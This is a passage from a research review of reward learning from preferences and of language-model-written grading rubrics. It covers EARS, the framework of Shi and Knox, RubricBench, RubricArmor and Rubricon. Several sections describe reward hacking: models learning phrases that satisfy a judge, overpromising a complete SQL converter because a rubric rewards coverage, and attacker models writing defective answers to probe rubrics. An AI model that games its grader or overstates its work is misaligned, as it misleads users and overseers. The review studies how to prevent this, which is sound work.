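On the first pandemic reward, neither method reached 0.5 with either description. The ground truth may partly explain this, because it contains a political penalty for tightening restrictions when few people are infected. Tightening by one stage when nobody is infected incurs a penalty of 10, the same as a step on which the entire population is critically ill. The realistic description includes an instruction to be "very hesitant" in such cases, but few readers would infer a penalty that large, so a labeller with ordinary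 common sense would score badly here.

EARS scored 0.73 on this pandemic reward when the preferences came from the ground-truth reward. Its features could evidently express much of the intended ranking, so the language model's labels were probably the weaker part. But the tests with ground-truth preferences favour EARS, because their labels contained information from the test set. A ground-truth reward scores states and actions, which imagined trajectories don't have. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead answered the questions with a substitute reward, based on feature totals and fitted to the true ranking of the 500 test trajectories. The tests with language-model labels don't have this problem.

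### What the proposed features contribute

To test the first stage, the researchers skipped it and sampled imagined values for the raw observations. With 2,000 noisy preferences from the ground truth, alignment fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on the first glucose reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the second. It fell by at least 0.3 on both pandemic rewards. A short list of features keeps the program from asking about variables that nobody cares about. Raw observations include many such variables, and because their weights are uncertain, pairs that differ on them look contested and the program asks about those pairs.

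EARS also needed fewer preferences than a network trained on real trajectories, and about as many as a second such network, or fewer. The networks were flexible and learned from raw observations and randomly chosen pairs, while EARS used selected questions and a linear reward over a short list of features. Because of these differences, the comparison doesn't show that imagined trajectories are as informative as real ones.

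The larger gap in the evidence is that nobody trained an agent on a reward from EARS. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues thought this would take too many resources, and they argue that the coefficient measures alignment more directly. But the test trajectories came from agents that were learning the true reward. An agent optimising the learned reward could find behaviour unlike anything in those trajectories, and a high coefficient doesn't show that the reward would score that behaviour correctly.

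### Can people judge impossible trajectories?

No human labelled any of the preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to reason meaningfully about trajectories that could never happen. The program can generate such trajectories because it draws each total separately. For example, a trajectory could have almost nobody critically ill but every hospital overwhelmed.

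This makes no difference to a labeller that applies fixed weights, but a person might respond to the implied story. Someone who sees a strict lockdown with many critical cases may conclude that the lockdown failed and reject it as pointless, and the program would treat the answer as evidence about how much they dislike restrictions. People would also find totals over the 5,760 steps of a glucose run hard to interpret. The tests with ground-truth preferences used 1,000 or 2,000 answers, and a person who took 15 seconds per answer would need more than four hours to give 1,000.

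*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* describes an earlier method that also uses "what if?" questions about invented behaviour. It generates the behaviour using a model, trained on existing data, of how the environment changes. This should keep the questions closer to what could happen. EARS doesn't need such data, but it has no comparable check on whether the behaviour in its questions is realistic.

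Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, mention a manuscript under review by Hatgis-Kessell that explores this kind of reward design with a human annotator. The manuscript has the same title as the EARS paper, so it is probably the same work rather than a separate study with people.

### Asking why each objective matters

Shi and Knox propose a way for people without expertise in reinforcement learning to build a linear reward. The person first lists everything they want from the task. They then ask why each item matters, and keep asking until the answers are things they value for their own sake. Finally, they need measurable outcomes to represent these objectives.

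| Initial objectives | Underlying objectives | Measured outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Minimise time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Minimise cost | Trip cost |
| Drive safely, drive smoothly | Minimise collisions, minimise passenger discomfort | Peak acceleration or jerk, passenger satisfaction |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. The questions remove some double counting. For example, a reward for both avoiding traffic and saving time would penalise the same delay twice. The questions can also bring up objectives that weren't on the original list. But the answers depend on what the person thinks of, and people forget things that matter to them, as Bond and colleagues' business students did.

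The measured outcomes can also fail to capture the objective. Peak acceleration is a poor measure of collisions, since a slow car can knock over a pedestrian with hardly a jolt. Shi and Knox recognise that an agent may exploit such gaps and suggest using several measures for one objective, because exploiting them all at once is harder.

### Choosing the cheapest set of reward terms

The first step usually produces more outcomes than people want to measure. Shi and Knox reduce the list with a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the second. Each variable has a penalty, such as the effort of measuring it. They look for the set of variables with the lowest total penalty that covers every outcome the person cares about.

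A set covers an outcome in one of two ways. Either the outcome is in the set, or it has causes in the graph and the set covers all of them. Suppose a person cares about trip time, fuel use and discomfort, and the graph has four arrows:

- route length → trip time
- route length → fuel use
- hard braking → fuel use
- hard braking → discomfort

Measuring the three outcomes would cost 10: 1 for trip time, 4 for fuel use and 5 for discomfort. Route length costs 1 to measure and hard braking costs 2. These two variables are the only causes in the graph, so measuring them covers all three outcomes at a cost of 3.

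Shi and Knox prove that a set covers the outcomes if and only if every path from a root cause to a desired outcome passes through a member of the set. Finding the lowest-cost cover is therefore a minimum-cut problem, which existing algorithms solve efficiently. Each variable is treated as a pipe whose capacity is its cost, and the lowest-cost cover is the set of pipes with the least total capacity whose removal stops all flow from the root causes to the outcomes. In the example, the maximum flow is 3, which equals the cost of that cover.

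Errors in the graph can lead to a wrong answer. This graph, for example, omits heavy traffic, which also affects trip time. A car rewarded for short routes and gentle braking might therefore take the shortest route into a traffic jam. Rewarding short trip times directly would discourage this without anyone having to list the causes of delay.

Even with a complete graph, the second step can undo some of the first. Asking why moves the list from means, such as avoiding traffic, to ends, such as saving time. The cover chosen in the second step may bring back the means because they are easier to measure. Rewarding a means can lead to poor results, as the stepping-stone example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* showed.

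### Cutting the space of weights

The last step sets the weights with preference queries. Like EARS, it invents the feature totals of the two options in each query. Only the direction of the weights matters, not their overall size. Each answer rules out the directions on one side of a flat boundary, and the program chooses each query so that this boundary passes through the centre of the remaining directions.

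With two reward terms, the direction is a single angle. Suppose 0° means that only saving minutes matters, and 90° means that only saving dollars matters. The first question offers a choice between a trip that is one minute shorter and a trip that is one dollar cheaper. Picking the shorter trip leaves only the angles below 45°. If each question halves the range, seven answers narrow it to 0.7°.

For n reward terms, the number of questions is at most proportional to

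n log κ, where κ = nR/ε

R is the size of the initial region of weights, and ε is the error the designer will accept. With four terms, a region of size 1 and an error of 0.01, κ is 400, and n log κ is about 35 with logarithms to base 2. Reducing the error to 0.001 raises this to about 48, so ten times the precision takes roughly 40% more questions. The bound leaves out a constant factor, so 35 and 48 aren't actual numbers of questions. The bound also depends on how much volume each answer removes. With several terms, a region can have a small volume and still be long and thin, which would leave one trade-off poorly determined.

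Shi and Knox's questions could be easier for people than those in EARS. Adding the same amounts to both options doesn't change the result of a linear comparison, so the program can move an unfamiliar pair towards outcomes the person recognises. It can also round the numbers.

The method's main weakness is that it cannot detect a mistaken answer, because the program never repeats a question and so the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox count this absence of conflict as an advantage. Suppose the person's true angle is 30°, so that a minute is worth about $1.73 to them, and they pick the cheaper trip by mistake in the first question. The program discards every angle below 45°. If the next six answers are correct, they all favor the lowest remaining angles, and the program finishes between 45° and 45.7°, where a minute is worth about a dollar. The error-free version of EARS has the same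 problem, because it also favors questions for which either answer is still possible.

Repeating a few questions would expose some mistakes but make the session longer. Shi and Knox support their framework with proofs and worked examples but report no experiments with people or in simulation, so it is unknown how much repetition people would need.

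## Grading rubrics written by language models as rewards

Shi and Knox's framework and EARS each use one list of features for a whole task, such as managing a lockdown. One list works badly for a language model, because a good answer about a drug dose needs different qualities from a good answer about Java code. Developers can instead have a language model write a separate list of criteria, called a rubric, for each prompt. A second language model, the judge, checks an answer against each criterion, and the weighted results become the reward.

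### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, score an answer y to a prompt x with

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Each criterion is a feature with two possible values, and the reward is linear in these features. Dividing by the total weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale. The judge computes the features, whereas code computed them in Eureka, so what a feature measures depends on the criterion's wording and how the judge interprets it.

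The model that writes the rubric labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues give these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. One of their rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The table applies a shortened version of the rubric to two invented answers. Answer A works through the formula and recommends all 780 units, while Answer B recommends 150 and explains the danger but shows no calculation.

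| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Warns about overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 5.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
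| Reward | | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The answer with five times the recommended dose scores slightly higher because, in a weighted sum, enough correct arithmetic can offset a dangerous recommendation. The result also depends on how strict the judge is. The full calculation criterion also mentions the reduced dose, and a judge who failed answer A on that criterion would lower the answer's reward to 0.38.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, perhaps because the judge can let one serious error, such as an overdose, decide the mark. But nobody can see how the judge combined the criteria.

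To train a model, the program samples 16 answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. A criterion that all 16 answers meet adds the same amount to every reward, which cancels out of the advantages, so a criterion affects training only while the answers differ on it. Once every answer passes every criterion, the model learns nothing more from that prompt, even if its answers could still be much better.

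### What the training results show

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. Compared with training on a judge's mark without a rubric, training with rubrics raised its scores, in relative terms, by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations that physicians wrote rubrics for, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The same small judge model supplied the training rewards and the HealthBench scores, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from learning what that judge accepts. GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem because its questions have fixed answers.

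A further experiment trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer helped about as much as a rubric written without one, and the combination helped most. The weights seemed to matter little. In another comparison, rubrics without the labels gave 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics. Surprisingly, the physicians' rubrics were no better than the model's, as long as the model had seen a reference answer.

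### How RubricBench compares the two kinds of rubric

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) found a large gap between human-written and model-written rubrics. The benchmark contains 1,147 difficult pairs of answers selected from existing preference datasets. In many pairs, the worse answer was better formatted, more confident in tone or at least one and a half times as long. Others had complicated instructions or hidden errors in the reasoning.

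For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. Most of the rubrics have four to six criteria. They include requirements that the user left unstated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people.

Zhang and colleagues then had language models pick the better answer in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric the models wrote themselves, and with the human rubric. These are four of the seven judges.

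| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from the human rubric, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

A survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, reports that human rubrics improved accuracy by 27% on average. This figure must be in percentage points, because the average improvement over all seven judges is about 26 points, while the relative improvements range from 37% to 57%.

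Without a rubric, two judges in the table did worse than guessing, which shows how misleading the pairs are. The gap was therefore measured on hard cases and would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts. Every judge did at least slightly better with its own rubric than with none, but Chen and colleagues describe a test on another benchmark in which simple generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%.

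The main problem was the rubrics, not the judges. On a sample of 100 pairs, people chose correctly 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics that Gemini had written. Language model judges also make some errors of their own. One wrote that an answer failed a requirement for complete, usable code, then picked it anyway for its better explanation.

### Rubric recall

To see what the generated rubrics lacked, Zhang and colleagues measured *rubric recall*:

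rubric recall = human criteria matched by at least one generated criterion / all human criteria

If a human rubric has five criteria and a generated one covers three of them, recall is 60%. A generated criterion matches a human one only if it tests the same requirement and isn't much broader, so "good quality" doesn't match "uses Markdown headings". A language model did the matching and agreed with people on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria.

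The best of five methods, CheckEval, reached 53.8%, with an average of 14.6 criteria per rubric, but it starts from broad criteria that people had selected. Of its criteria, 68.7% matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call this share the "hallucination rate", which is too harsh, since a criterion can be sensible without appearing on a list of five.

A separate analysis gives a better measure of useless criteria. Claude 4.5 Haiku rated how necessary each criterion was from 1 to 5, and gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of model-written criteria and 10.1% of human-written ones. The average ratings were close, at 3.68 for the models' criteria and 3.83 for the human ones. Models therefore write irrelevant criteria more often than people do, but the difference is modest. The rater was also a language model, and may have undervalued requirements that a prompt only implies.

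### An impossible request

In one RubricBench prompt, a user asks for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries and wants it to "handle all the cases". The two systems differ too much for this to be realistic.

| | Human rubric | Model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | The answer must acknowledge that covering every case is unrealistic | No criterion |
| Scope | It must define which queries it supports and which it excludes | It must cover all cases |
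| Code | It must implement the supported queries | It must use particular libraries and a particular design pattern |

One answer was a partial converter presented as a complete one. The other explained the problem and offered code for a limited set of queries. The human rubric favoured the second answer, and the model's rubric favoured the first.

The model's rubric had no feature for honesty about feasibility. It also required full coverage, so the honest answer's main strength counted as a failure. Training on such a rubric would teach a model to promise more than it can deliver.

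The same thing happened when a user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, but the model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% beat one that asked. On safety prompts, where the right response is often to refuse, Gemini 3 Flash made the correct choice only 25% of the time using its own rubrics with one method, compared with 91% using human rubrics. In the published example, the model's rubric required details that the answer should have withheld.

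These mistakes all come from the model treating the prompt as a list of things to deliver, without checking whether anyone should deliver them. A reference answer could help. If an expert's answer to the Java question had explained that full conversion was unrealistic, a model given that answer could have made this a criterion. Reference answers may be why model-written rubrics did so well in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, although medical questions may also be easier to write rubrics for.

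### More computation did not close the gap

When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of sampled rubrics from four to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. This suggests that the models weren't missing criteria just by chance, since more attempts should then have found them. Having the models revise their rubrics changed accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

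Adding human criteria did help. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two randomly chosen criteria from each human rubric, well above its best score with its own rubrics, and 85.3% with eight. So the models seem to repeat the same omissions, and sampling more rubrics from the same prompt is unlikely to correct them. However, these experiments tested only simple ways of using computation, and the later methods use it differently.

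### How training exploits a weak rubric

When a judge compares two existing answers, only faults already in those answers can mislead it. Training generates new answers and reinforces whichever score highest, so it can also produce and reinforce new faults that mislead the judge. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two weaknesses that let a bad answer earn full marks.

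The first is an *omitted criterion*. In their example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only the name of the city, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

The second is an *underspecified criterion*, which is present but too vague. A rubric for a question about convergence asks for a definition without stating what a correct one must contain, so an answer with a wrong definition passes. (This is a fault in how the rubric measures a concern, unlike the robot's poorly taught features, which were well defined but had uncertain weights.)

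An omission from a rubric does the most damage when the missing quality competes with one that earns points. A model can score higher by claiming to handle every SQL query, because admitting a limit would lower its score for coverage. Saying that Paris is in Asia earns no extra points, so training merely fails to correct that error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers the SQL case, where optimisation lowers whatever the reward leaves out when that raises what it includes.

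A vague criterion leaves more to the judge's interpretation. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a disagreement rate of 27.9% for criteria that called for critical analysis, about six points above the overall rate, and 21.1% for criteria that asked for an explanation. On vague criteria, a model in training can learn which phrases satisfy the judge without improving its analysis. However, the study sorted criteria by keywords and didn't test whether clearer wording would reduce disagreement.

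Chen and colleagues cite a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, some true reward exists that the criteria can't predict at all, so adding more criteria to a list meant for every task isn't a complete solution. Rubrics written for each prompt don't assume a fixed set, but each one still has to include the criteria that matter for its prompt.

### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor, the method in Yang and colleagues' paper, looks for such weaknesses before training starts. A language model drafts a rubric, and the program then repeats these steps:

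1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. The judge checks whether the answer really gets full marks.
3. A separate quality judge checks whether the defect is present and serious.
4. If both checks succeed, a repair model revises the rubric.
5. The program keeps the revision if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

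The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision. For the question about France, an answer that puts Paris in Asia would pass the first rubric, and the repair would add a criterion for Paris's location.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of preference pairs. Rubrics written directly from the prompt picked the better answer 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the strongest rival method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. The rubrics grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark, so the gain more likely came from better criteria than from additional ones.

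Accuracy was lower, at 71.7%, when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a bad answer. A written answer lets the judge check whether the rubric already catches the defect. The size of the improvement depended on the model. On JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct answers, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but by less than one point with GLM-5.1, which started at 85.4%.

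The researchers also trained three small models on 2,000 prompts from real users. Models trained with RubricArmor's rubrics had the best score in 13 of 15 comparisons. One model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with direct rubrics and 33.6% after training with RubricArmor's. Since the adjustment removes the benefit of writing longer answers, this is some evidence that RubricArmor's rubrics are harder to exploit. But a language model judged the results, and Yang and colleagues didn't count how often the trained models exploited a rubric.

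The same language model acts as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If it doesn't classify an overpromising answer as defective, the loop won't fix that weakness in the rubric. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can end up in the rubric.

### Testing criteria on strong and weak answers

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, add evidence from real answers. Their program collects five answers from a stronger model and three from a weaker one. For each criterion c, it computes

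edge(c) = share of strong-model answers that pass − share of weak-model answers that pass

If 80% of the strong model's answers and 50% of the weak model's pass a criterion, its edge is 0.3. A criterion that every answer passes has an edge of zero, and a negative edge suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing.

The program drafts five rubrics and keeps the one with the highest average edge. It then adds useful criteria from the other drafts, checks that the rubric covers everything in the prompt, and probes for gaps. One probe, similar to RubricArmor's attack, uses a deliberately bad answer. Another looks for what is missing from an answer written to meet every criterion. The program then removes any criterion that has an edge below −0.10 or that an evasive answer could satisfy, and repeats the adding and pruning.

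Tkachenko and colleagues tested the generated rubrics by using them to rank answers from eight other models, some newer than the one that wrote the rubrics, and comparing these rankings with those from experts' rubrics. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, averaged 0.428 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.393 for the best rival method. In the first round, probing with bad answers brought the largest single improvement, from 0.362 to 0.388, which supports RubricArmor's approach.

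They also trained a model on HealthBench prompts. It scored 4.5% higher under the physicians' rubrics than the same model trained with the rival's rubrics, and the advantage remained when two other judges graded the answers. On these prompts, the generator had an expert's answer to work from.

RubricBench remained difficult. Rubricon's rubrics were correct on 59.8% of pairs, even though the test counted only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10. A coding agent with no restrictions on how it built rubrics scored 59.3%, and the standard error was 1.9 points. Zhang and colleagues' judges reached similar figures with their own rubrics, so Rubricon appears to have closed little of the gap.

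The edge may be part of the reason. Using it assumes that the stronger model's answers are better in the respect that a criterion measures. If the stronger model presents a more ambitious converter as complete, while the weaker one states that it can't cover everything, a criterion about feasibility has a negative edge and the program deletes it.

### Criteria from five roles

In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (July 2026) proposed a simpler way to widen a rubric. They prompt a language model five times, as a user, an expert in the subject, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. In each role, the model writes three to seven criteria and weights them from 1 to 3. A program then pools the lists and removes exact duplicates.

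Their example is another impossible request, to analyze the strategy and history of every company listed on the NASDAQ. The rubric from a single general prompt gave the most weight to covering all the companies. The pooled rubric rewarded acknowledging that this was impractical and proposing a manageable scope. The Java rubric lacked this kind of criterion, which the model produced here without a reference answer.

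Across five models and three benchmarks, the pooled rubrics were 3.1 to 16.4 points more accurate than the best of the compared methods. Having more criteria doesn't fully explain this gain. With the smallest model, pooling five rubrics from the same general prompt gave 43.9% and 45.1% accuracy on two benchmarks, while pooling rubrics from the five roles gave 51.2% and 55.1%. Training with the roles' rubrics raised a small model's score on the hard part of HealthBench from 25.6% to 32.1%, compared with 28.7% for the best alternative.

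This partly qualifies the finding that more computation doesn't help. Repeating one prompt tends to leave out the same criteria each time, but changing the point of view can bring out criteria that the model could already write. Fu and colleagues didn't test the method on RubricBench, so it is unclear how much of that gap the method would close.

Pooling also affects the weights. If three roles each write a differently worded criterion about clarity with a weight of 2, clarity has a total weight of 6, twice that of any single core requirement. Fu and colleagues keep such near-duplicates because agreement between roles may indicate importance. But one model plays all the roles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between five people. The roles are also the same for every question, and none of them represents, for example, a patient or someone the answer might harm.

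### Are human rubrics the right standard?

RubricBench treats its human-written rubrics as correct, but nine annotators with experience in evaluating language models wrote all of them, and other people might have written different criteria. The merging process kept only what the annotators agreed on and removed anything subjective, so it could drop a concern that mattered to one of them.

The best method's recall of 53.8% is hard to interpret without knowing how well one annotator's draft recovers the criteria in another's. Zhang and colleagues had two independent drafts for every prompt but report agreement only on whether criteria match, not on how much the drafts overlapped. If annotators typically recovered 60% of each other's criteria, the best method would be close to human performance, but it would be far behind if they recovered 90%.

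There is more evidence on whether people agree when they apply criteria written by someone else, but it is mixed. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters of student answers reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine but only 5 of 31 in economics. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), two people without specialist knowledge applied criteria based on the views of the communities concerned. Their agreement varied widely between artifacts and was especially low for the guide cane, a mobility aid for blind people. The written criteria omitted some of the visual details that community members had relied on.

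Experts' rubrics can also conflict with the experts' own work. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the human-written answers in HealthBench didn't score highly under its physicians' rubrics, and they dropped the chemistry questions from another benchmark because the expert criteria were vague or inconsistent. In legal tasks that Chen and colleagues describe, rubric scores correlated at only 0.150 with the true quality ranking, compared with 0.908 when experts compared answers directly. Lawyers could evidently recognise a better answer without being able to list what made it better.

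The objection is therefore strong against rubric recall and the necessity ratings, which take a particular list or a particular rater as the standard. It is weaker against the accuracy results, which compare the answer a rubric favors with a recorded preference, using pairs of answers from existing datasets. The human rubrics predicted these preferences far better than the models' rubrics did, so they captured more than their writers' private tastes. The Java example also leaves little room for taste, since few users would want code that only looks complete.

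Model-written rubrics also represent a particular view. Chen and colleagues cite research in which generated rubrics were consistent within one language model but differed considerably between models. Most of these generators also write a rubric for a new prompt without any human judgement as input, whereas Inverse Constitutional AI derives its principles from people's choices.

Where people disagree, a better list of criteria isn't enough, because none of these methods adjusts the weights to the person asking. RubricArmor weights all criteria equally, while Rubricon and the five roles let the language model set the weights, so a user who wants a quick answer and one who wants every caveat get the same reward function.

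Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics. Review lets people recognise concerns they would have forgotten to list, as Bond and colleagues' students did when shown a ready-made list of objectives. But a reviewer shown only the model's criteria for the Java converter would see a plausible list of libraries and design patterns, and would still have to notice on their own that the request was impossible.
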